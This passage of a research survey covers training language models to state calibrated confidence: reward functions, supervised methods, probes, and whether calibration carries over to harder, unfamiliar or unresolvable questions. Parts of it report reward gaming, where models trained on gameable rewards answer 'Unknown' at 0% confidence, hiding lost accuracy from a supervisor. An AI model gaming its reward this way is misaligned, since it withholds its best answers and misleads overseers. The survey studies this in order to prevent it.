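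Tan and colleagues did find gaming on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model from the same family, on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. Each question normally has two relevant paragraphs, and when fewer remain, the model has to rely more on what it learned in earlier training. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Both relevant paragraphs | One | Neither |
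|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The pattern fits the theory. The doubled Brier penalty lowers accuracy by about a sixth when the model has both paragraphs and by more than half when it has neither. Log loss, which has the higher break-even point, lowers accuracy more. Some models trained with gameable rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user may prefer that to a guess, but a supervisor who wants the model's best answer doesn't get it, and may not notice this from overall accuracy if the model is improving on other questions.

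On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both gameable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. The theory predicts a smaller drop for the doubled Brier penalty. With the binary reward, the model got 53% of the easier problems right, so it must have had a better-than-even chance on some of them, and honest attempts at those would have earned more than giving up. On the original HotpotQA, neither reward lowered accuracy by much more than a percentage point. A gameable reward may therefore do no visible harm on one dataset and ruin training on another, and Tan and colleagues do not establish why.

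### Overconfident and underconfident rewards

Many rewards pass both parts of the test, and a perfectly trained model would report its belief under any of them that has a positive k. Real training is imperfect, so it matters how much each reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes them equally. Tan and colleagues compare it with rewards that are more lenient towards one or the other. The "Brier-log hybrid", which is more lenient towards underconfidence, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

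The table shows how much expected reward a model with a belief of 70% loses by overstating or understating its confidence by 20 points. "Overconfidence-4" is one of the rewards that penalize overconfidence less heavily.

| Reward | Loss if it states 90% | Loss if it states 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

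The trained models mostly followed this order. Those trained with the binary reward were the most overconfident, and overconfidence declined as the penalty for it grew. The main exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where it often failed to produce output in the required format.

A supervisor who fears overconfidence more than underconfidence might therefore choose the hybrid, but it can reduce accuracy. Although Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the rewards that pass their test, the hybrid's accuracy on easy, medium and hard DeepMath-103K problems was 33%, 23% and 29%, compared with 51%, 38% and 40% for RLCR. The hybrid gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but it offers little reward for an uncertain answer. If a model believes its answer has a 40% chance of being correct and reports that honestly, its expected reward is 0.09, compared with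 0.16 under RLCR. This may have weakened the incentive to solve hard problems, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

### Penalties tied to an abstention threshold

Another approach is to tell the model how sure it must be before it answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, build on a scheme of this kind by Kalai and colleagues. The supervisor chooses a threshold t and announces the scores in the prompt:

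- a right answer earns 1;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of zero the scheme becomes the binary reward, and at 50% it becomes the scoring used in AA-Omniscience, the factual test in Anthropic's system card.

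With a single threshold, we can learn only whether the model's belief is above or below it. Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 for the binary reward.

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model for all the thresholds at once by picking a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. This failed in early experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often at zero, where a wrong guess scored no worse than a refusal.

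They then had the model state its confidence q. For any threshold t, a fixed rule submits the answer if q is at least t and abstains otherwise. The model's reward is its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalties finite, Wu and colleagues first rescale the scores at each threshold to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. The rescaling doesn't change when the model should answer, because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is higher than 2t − 1 exactly when p is above t.

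The rule answers at thresholds up to q and abstains at those above it. Abstaining contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The average score is therefore

- for a right answer, q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²;
- for a wrong answer, −q + (q − q²) = −q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

The derivation also explains why exaggeration lowers the model's expected reward by (q − p)². If the model states 90% when its belief is 70%, the rule submits answers at thresholds between 70% and 90%, where it should have abstained. Each answer submitted at a threshold t in that range loses 2(t − p) on average, and adding up these losses over the range gives 0.2², or 0.04. Understating confidence by the same amount lowers the expected reward equally, because the rule then abstains when it should have answered.

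If the supervisor averages the original scores without rescaling them, she gets the Brier-log hybrid instead. That reward penalizes overconfidence heavily because the original penalties grow without limit as the threshold approaches 1. She can also give some thresholds more weight, for example if a wrong answer would be especially harmful in the intended use. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is such a weighted average, plus one constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. Choosing among these rewards therefore means deciding which thresholds matter most.

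### Results on the training task

In their main test of RLCR, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some of them. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence. The table gives results on held-out HotpotQA questions. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

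| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Binary reward, confidence from classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. On this test set of 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 from sampling error alone.

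Most of the improvement was in calibration rather than resolution. Stating 63% for every answer would have lowered the binary-reward model's Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. The binary-reward model's stated confidence also left out useful information. The average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although those probabilities were badly calibrated.

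Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the official answer word for word, so some of the model's stated uncertainty may be about whether its wording would match rather than whether its answer was correct.

Further tests checked whether the improvement came from the reward or from the instruction to discuss uncertainty. Giving the binary-reward model the same instruction lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the discussion, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and wrote less than half as much text. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

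RLCR's advantage was smaller elsewhere, so the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is not typical. On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier matched its ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR matched that AUROC only when Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

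Wu and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the error was 0.032, compared with 0.223 for the binary reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, it was 0.177, compared with 0.560. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the binary reward on both tests.

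As part of ordinary training, the algorithm Wu and colleagues used trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. With a binary reward, this amounts to predicting the chance of a right answer with the Brier score as the loss. The critic's predictions were even better calibrated on the harder set, BeyondAIME, with a calibration error of 0.061. A supervisor who only needs a good probability could use the critic, but its predictions are not statements by the model, so they cannot show whether the model reports its beliefs.

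*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

### Supervised training

The supervisor can also teach a model to state its confidence without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model answer a question and mark the answer right or wrong. They then look at the probability the model assigns to each confidence it could state next, from 0% to 100%. The loss is the average Brier score over all these possible statements:

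Σ rᵢ (c − i/100)²,

where rᵢ is the probability that the model states i%, and c is again 1 or 0. As with the ordinary Brier score, honesty pays: the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to its belief.

This has two advantages over reinforcement learning. Training uses the model's probabilities for all 101 statements at once instead of trying them one by one. And since the loss scores confidence in an answer the model has already given, it doesn't reward the model for choosing a worse answer, though it doesn't reward better answers either.

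Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two earlier methods did worse on all three models. With Llama, SaySelf, which bases its training targets on the consistency of many sampled answers, reached an ECE of 0.34, and LACIE, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, reached 0.30.

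ConfTuner also needs much less training data and time. It needed 2,000 training answers and four minutes on four graphics processors. LACIE needed 100,000 answers and 26 minutes, and SaySelf needed nine million answers and two hours.

Llama's gain was again mostly in calibration, since its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.79, so its stated confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. ConfTuner's results are not directly comparable with RLCR's because the two studies started from different versions of the models and prepared the questions differently.

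*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which concerns models that choose from a fixed list of options, gives a general reason to prefer direct training when possible. If the supervisor knows which option is right, she can apply the scoring rule to the model's probabilities for all the options. This leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the sampling noise. She needs reinforcement learning if she finds out only whether the model's choice was right.

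### Which method to use

The best choice depends mainly on whether the supervisor also wants to improve the model's answers and whether she needs the model itself to state its confidence.

| Purpose | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Improve answers and stated confidence together | RLCR | Weak incentive to improve on hard questions |
| Calibrate a model that already answers well | ConfTuner | Does not improve answers; worked poorly on one of three models |
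| Get a probability from any source | Classifier or critic | Reveals nothing about what the model would say |
| Make the model abstain below one known level | Threshold penalty | Reveals only which side of the threshold its belief is on |
| Punish overconfidence heavily | Brier-log hybrid | Lost much accuracy on difficult mathematics |

For most supervisors already using reinforcement learning, RLCR is a sensible default. It needs only the correctness marks they already collect, and it has no penalty weight to tune. Supervisors who prefer another reward should check how much reward a right answer gets at the lowest confidence the model can state. During training, they should also track accuracy separately on easy and hard questions, because gaming appears first on the hard ones and an improving ECE can hide it.

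The rest of the training setup can undermine a good reward. A model might avoid the penalty by leaving out its confidence or stating it in an unreadable form, so Tan and colleagues treat a missing number as the worst possible one for that answer. They also changed the training algorithm, as did Damani and colleagues. The standard version compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Tan and colleagues removed the division because it biases stated confidence.

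With any of these methods, the model learns to predict the marks it receives, so errors in the answer key will distort its stated confidence. Good results on the training task also do not guarantee good calibration on other kinds of questions.

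## Whether language models stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions

A supervisor can train and score a model's stated confidence only on questions whose answers she can check, but she needs it most when she can't check the answer. Whether the training still works on those questions depends on how they differ from the ones used in training.

### Three kinds of shift

Unfamiliar questions may be about another subject, as when a model trained on mathematics has to state its confidence about law. They may be harder, so that a model trained on problems it usually solves has to judge problems it usually fails, or they may be unresolvable.

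Researchers can test calibration on new subjects and harder questions directly, because those questions still have an answer key. Unresolvable questions have none, so the results of those tests can only be indirect evidence about them. This evidence is imperfect because an unresolvable question may be on a familiar subject and not appear hard, yet whatever stops the supervisor from settling it may also have led the model to a wrong answer.

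Many experiments test models on questions that are both harder and on a new subject. Researchers often train a model on mathematics and test it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. A small model may get about 80% of the mathematics questions right but only 5% of the SimpleQA questions, so a calibration failure could come from the new subject or the greater difficulty.

### The condition for carry-over

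Suppose a model has some internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right. One such signal is how often it gives the same answer when someone asks the question repeatedly. Calibration training teaches the model to translate each level of this signal, s, into a stated confidence:

q(s) = Pr(answer is correct | signal = s, question is checked).

The model then applies the same translation to new questions. It stays calibrated on them if, for every level of the signal,

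Pr(answer is correct | signal = s, question is new) = Pr(answer is correct | signal = s, question is checked).

A given signal must correspond to the same accuracy in both sets. For multicalibration to carry over to a new population, the recorded features of a question must similarly correspond to the same accuracy in both populations.

Suppose the signal is strong on half of 1,000 checked questions and half of 1,000 unresolvable ones, and weak on the others. When the signal is strong, the model answers 90% of the checked questions correctly but only 60% of the unresolvable ones.

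| Signal | Stated confidence | Accuracy on checked questions | Accuracy on unresolvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the checked questions, the model has an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.74. On the unresolvable ones, its ECE is 0.15, its Brier score is 0.29 and its AUROC is 0.55. Stating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score on these questions, 0.25. In both sets, the supervisor sees 90% confidence on half of the answers and 50% on the other half, so she can't tell from the stated confidence that the model does worse on the unresolvable questions.

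The model may be entirely honest in this example. If nothing in its information distinguishes the two sets, that information supports 90% in both.

A change in how often the signal is strong does not by itself break calibration. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 new questions gave a strong signal, but the model still got 90% of those and 50% of the rest right. It would answer 180 + 400 = 580 correctly, and its average stated confidence would be 58%. Harder questions therefore need not break calibration, as long as the signal weakens along with accuracy.

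### CalibratedMath

In 2022, Lin and colleagues ran an early test of whether a language model stays calibrated on unfamiliar questions, using a set of arithmetic problems called CalibratedMath. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using its measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target. They trained it on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on problems with more than one right answer. The model's stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on the test problems.

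The result showed that a model could learn more than a fixed confidence level for each familiar type of problem. But every question was still arithmetic, with answers anyone could check on a calculator.

### Training on several subjects

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested a much larger change of subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, two models that newer ones have since replaced. For each training question, they took these steps:

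1. Sample ten answers from the model and record the share that agree with the most common one.
2. Find how often answers with that level of agreement are right across the checked questions.
3. Train the model to give the most common answer, with this accuracy as its stated confidence. A little random noise in the target discourages it from memorizing a few round numbers.

This method measures how often the model's sampled answers agree, then uses checked answers to convert that agreement into a probability of being correct. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the second step and used raw agreement as the target, AUROC hardly changed, but ECE on the training subjects was 0.27 higher on average. The model could learn from its own samples which answers were more likely to be correct, but not how likely.

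The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the first row, the model was trained only on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. For the other rows, it was trained on GSM8K, the trivia set TriviaQA and the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro together. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MetaMedQA covers medicine and LegalBench covers law.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
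|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (training subject) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Across the three new sets, ECE fell by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.57 in the training subjects. The difference is partly due to the starting points, since an ECE of 0.10 leaves little room for improvement. AUROC rose on all three new sets, by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.17 in the training subjects.

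On TruthfulQA, the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration got worse. Training may have lowered its confidence too far. The untrained model was severely overconfident on GSM8K, where an ECE of 0.75 implies that it got at most about a quarter of the questions right. A model that learns to lower its confidence on questions like these may also lower it where that confidence was already about right. Another possibility is that agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are right on TruthfulQA, because a model can repeat a popular misconception every time. These explanations can't be distinguished from the ECE figures alone.

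Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to another way of expressing confidence. In the second task, the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task alone did not improve its numerical confidence on the new subjects. The average change in ECE was 0.00, and AUROC fell by 0.02, within the margin of error. Training on numerical confidence alone did not improve the comparisons either.

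Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give numerical confidence estimates and to make comparisons as separate routines. If training merely taught the model to report a single sense of its own reliability, better estimates should bring better comparisons. Good calibration in one format therefore gives a supervisor only weak evidence about calibration in another.

Training on both tasks together worked better. ECE fell to 0.15 on MetaMedQA and LegalBench, but on TruthfulQA it was 0.13, still above its original value. Llama-3.1-70B also stated its confidence better after joint training, but it compared questions slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

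### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with RLCR, the reward that subtracts the Brier score from correctness. They then tested the model on six datasets outside that task: trivia, obscure facts, common-sense questions, graduate-level science and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows averages over the six.

| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE elsewhere | Brier score elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
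|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The binary reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA, the training task, but raised it on average on other tasks, because accuracy improved only on HotpotQA. RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE on those other tasks, but it was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error as often high in absolute terms.

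The RLCR paper suggests three possible reasons why the method works as well as it does on new datasets. The model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, it has to keep adjusting that number as its accuracy improves during training, and it can draw on the same internal processing that produced the answer. The paper tests only the first. Without the written reasoning about uncertainty, ECE on the new datasets was 0.26 instead of 0.21, so this reasoning helps but explains only part of the gain.

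Training on mathematics gave similar results. Average ECE on five other datasets was 0.25 with RLCR, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model and 0.49 with the binary reward. Adding the 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis to RLCR lowered ECE to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy on those datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%, so a supervisor who looked only at calibration would have chosen the less accurate version.

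Wu and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA. Its smoothed calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge, and the rise in AUROC partly supports this. But the model got only about 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.459 means its average stated confidence was still around 40% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar calibration error, but GPT-5, which they tested without extra training, had an error of only 0.098.

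In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by having models state one probability before they started reasoning and another after they answered. The first number should match the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the problem, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems and evaluated the second number. The table compares ECE after this training with ECE before any calibration training and after RLCR.

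| Test questions | 7B: before | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: before | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lower error in every row. The larger model's error on GPQA, 0.025, was as low as its error on mathematics, so a change of subject does not always worsen calibration. SimpleQA remained difficult for both models. The mathematics results may look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

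In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the two training targets, so that the model was trained to produce each number using the target meant for the other. On mathematics, the 7B model's ECE was 0.024 with the swapped targets and 0.028 with the proper ones, so a supervisor would have had no reason to prefer either. On SimpleQA, it was 0.529 with the swapped targets and 0.296 with the proper ones. Two training methods can therefore look equally good on checked questions but differ greatly on unfamiliar ones.

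### Lower confidence or better discrimination

Untrained models are usually overconfident, so a model can reduce its calibration error on many new datasets by lowering its confidence on every answer. This makes its confidence estimates less misleading, but it does not help a supervisor decide which answers to trust.

AUROC can separate the two effects because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels. The Brier score can too, if we compare it with the score of a model that has the same accuracy and states that accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is b(1 − b) for accuracy b. The table gives the AUROC and this Brier comparison for models trained only on mathematics.

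| Model and test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier for stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER 7B, GPQA | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| CALIBER 7B, TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.269 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| CALIBER 7B, SimpleQA | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.585 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| CALIBER 30B, GPQA | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.259 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| CALIBER 30B, TriviaQA | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
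| CALIBER 30B, SimpleQA | 0.583 | 0.673 | 0.849 | 0.214 | 0.047 |
| Wu and colleagues, SimpleQA | 0.561 | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.341 | 0.055 |

The 7B model's calibration on GPQA improved only because it stated lower confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it would have scored slightly better by stating 38% every time. The 30B model did get better at telling them apart on the same questions. On TriviaQA, a subject it never saw in calibration training, its AUROC improved substantially, from 0.597 to 0.857.

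On SimpleQA, all three models became somewhat better at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be right, but they were rarely right, and the probabilities they stated were too high to reflect that. Their Brier scores were several times worse than that of a model that always stated about 5%.

The RLCR results for HotpotQA fall between these cases. Stating 56% confidence on every question in all six new datasets would have given an average Brier score of about 0.25, so a general drop in confidence could account for most of the fall from 0.41 to 0.21, but not all of it. AUROC also rose from 0.54 to 0.68.

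A supervisor could not use the constant forecast on unresolvable questions, because she would not know the average accuracy to state. For the same reason, she could not tell whether a general drop in confidence was too small or too large. Better discrimination is more useful to her, because it lets her choose the more reliable answers even if the stated confidence levels are wrong.

### Harder questions in the same subject

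Results on mathematics competitions come closer to isolating the effect of difficulty. The model that Wu and colleagues trained was tested on the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and the harder BeyondAIME set.

| Test | Accuracy | Smoothed calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.955 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.951 |
| BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |

Calibration error rose more than fivefold as accuracy fell by almost half. The model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but a given level of confidence no longer meant the same accuracy. The evidence is thin, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems and BeyondAIME has 100. The problems may also differ in more than difficulty. Still, a supervisor who trains a model on problems she can check and then moves on to harder ones should expect its confidence to remain more reliable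 for ranking answers than for predicting accuracy.

### Reading confidence from internal states

A supervisor with access to a model's internals can train a linear probe, which predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Probes often beat untrained stated confidence within one subject. For example, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that probes had a lower ECE than the stated confidence of five open models in factual recall, logic and mathematics. But probes trained on one subject have mostly failed on others.

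Damani and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) with a probe and two separately trained classifiers. After training on HotpotQA, all four had a higher expected calibration error on other datasets than on HotpotQA itself. The error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for RLCR, from 0.07 to 0.24 and from 0.09 to 0.33 for the classifiers, and from 0.10 to 0.38 for the probe. After training on mathematics, the methods were closer together, with errors on other datasets of 0.25 for RLCR, 0.27 and 0.33 for the classifiers, and 0.30 for the probe.

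In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on more combinations of subjects. Before a model answers a question, their probes predict how often it will get it right. The team sampled 100 answers to each question and scored the prediction against the share that were right, so these Brier scores are not comparable with those above. The table gives results for Olmo-3-7B, an open model. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems.

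| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.292 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.110 | 0.040 |
| SimpleQA | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.334 | 0.013 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.275 | 0.313 |

The GSM8K probe worked almost as well on harder mathematics as on GSM8K, but it scored nearly twice as badly as random numbers on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA probe failed in the same way on GSM8K.

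This is probably because the probes mainly learned how easy their training set was. Olmo-3-7B gets 93% of GSM8K right and 2% of SimpleQA, so a probe trained on either set can score well by predicting close to that set's average accuracy, which is badly wrong for the other set. The pattern is clearest for gpt-oss-20b, where a probe trained on the model's SimpleQA answers scored 0.85 on GSM8K, and stating 4% for every question would have scored about 0.87.

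Training a probe on a broader mix of questions helped with the subjects in the mix. For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored 0.115 on TriviaQA, 0.037 on GSM8K, and 0.040 on SimpleQA. On MMLU and GPQA, which cover other subjects, mixing gave no consistent benefit across models.

Kale's experiments suggest that average difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Kale trained predictors on a model's internal states before it answered, to match the estimates of a probe that had access to its state after it answered. With 500 training examples, the predictors' expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.23 on the dataset the examples came from, depending on the model. On other datasets in the same domain, such as a second trivia set, it was between 0.25 and 0.31.

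When predictors trained on one subject were tested on another, average ECE was between 0.56 and 0.63, and it did not fall steadily as the number of training examples from the first subject rose from 25 to 500. Probes trained directly on correctness did equally badly. Kale had balanced the datasets so that right answers made up between 35% and 65% of each. Always stating 50% would therefore have given an ECE of at most 0.15, and stating one dataset's average on another would have been off by at most 30 points. The actual errors were about twice as large as that, which means that the predictors gave extreme values on unfamiliar subjects.

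Results in the training subject can be misleading. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the critic was the best-calibrated method on BeyondAIME, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for stated confidence. It ranked the SimpleQA answers about as well as stated confidence did (AUROC 0.73 compared with 0.70), so the main problem was again the overall level of its predictions.

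Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reported another encouraging result for internal signals in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a study of AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. They summarized the probabilities an agent assigned to its own words in 48 features, such as how those probabilities changed from step to step, and fitted a simple logistic formula to predict whether the agent would succeed. A general version trained on a mix of datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared on GAIA, a set of difficult tool-using tasks outside its training data. Features like these may depend less on subject matter than raw activations do, and the broad training mix probably helped too.

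These results give a supervisor no reason to assume that a probe avoids the problems of stated confidence. In the direct comparisons, stated confidence usually held up at least as well as probes. Like stated confidence, a probe also depends on checked answers, because it must be trained on them to interpret a model's internal states.

### Using fewer checked answers

If checked answers are scarce, a supervisor may want to save them for the one thing that only they can provide, the link between signal and accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, divided training in this way. Their method, EliCal, has two stages:

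1. The model answers each of about 560,000 factual questions 20 times, and a small added component learns to predict how far those answers agree with its default answer. This stage needs no answer key.
2. The same component then learns from 1,000 questions with checked answers to predict the share of answers that are right.

Across ten question sets, five of them from outside the training data, EliCal with those 1,000 labels reached about 98% of the performance of training with all 560,000. It also did better than training on checked answers alone on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions differ in format as well as subject. The training leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, and the added component produces the confidence. Like the critic's predictions, this confidence therefore does not show what the model itself would report.

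Because the first stage doesn't need correct answers, a supervisor could include unresolvable questions in it. The component would then learn how consistently the model gives the same answer on the questions that matter. The second stage would still rely on checked questions to convert that agreement into an estimate of accuracy. If 90% agreement meant 90% accuracy on checked questions but 60% on unresolvable ones, more first-stage data would not reveal the difference. Ni and colleagues did not test this use.

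### Designs that could stand in for unresolvable questions

All these experiments split questions by dataset. None split them by what a supervisor could resolve, although researchers could do so by giving the role of supervisor to someone who knows less than they do:

1. Collect questions with reliable expert answers, and keep the answers hidden from a weak supervisor, such as a non-specialist or a smaller model.
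2. Let the supervisor check whatever she can within a fixed time, including any mistakes she makes.
3. Train a stronger model's stated confidence only on the questions she managed to settle.
4. Use the expert answers to measure its calibration on the questions she could not settle.

The researchers would also need a comparison group. They could train a second copy on checked questions with the same mix of subjects and difficulty as those the supervisor could not settle. If the first copy were worse calibrated than the second on the unsettled questions, the likely cause would be the limits of the supervisor's knowledge rather than a change of subject or difficulty.

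Such a test could detect a large failure with few expert answers. In the example where a signal means 90% accuracy on checked questions and 60% on the rest, the researchers could check 30 answers that the model gave with 90% confidence. If the confidence were accurate, they would expect 27 right answers, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but they would find about 18.

Researchers could also record a model's confidence on questions that nobody can yet settle, such as open conjectures in mathematics, and score it as answers arrive. However, experts are likely to settle the easier questions first, so good calibration on those may not extend to the ones that stay open.

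None of the studies in this section used either design. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closest. It kept the true answers for the final test but mainly measured whether the strong models' answers were right. A version that trained and scored stated confidence could reuse much of its set-up.

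## Whether calibration training carries over in people

Psychologists were training people to state calibrated probabilities decades before anyone tried it with language models, and they faced the same problem of transfer. An intelligence analyst can practise on general-knowledge questions, whose answers are easy to look up, but the practice is meant to improve her calibration in her own work, where answers may come late or never. If it does, she may have become better at judging what she knows, or just less confident about everything.

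### The first experiments

Adams and Adams reported partial transfer of calibration training in 1961. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues trained people on a series of tasks and found that their calibration also improved on a separate task, though by less than on the training tasks.

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reported the most intensive early training. In the first experiment, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had the same result. About a third of the subjects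 already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain.

The two experiments trained only 24 people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?*, retested 15 of them between three months and a year after the training. The new test had 500 questions, each with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more people. Twelve untrained people took the same test, as did eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

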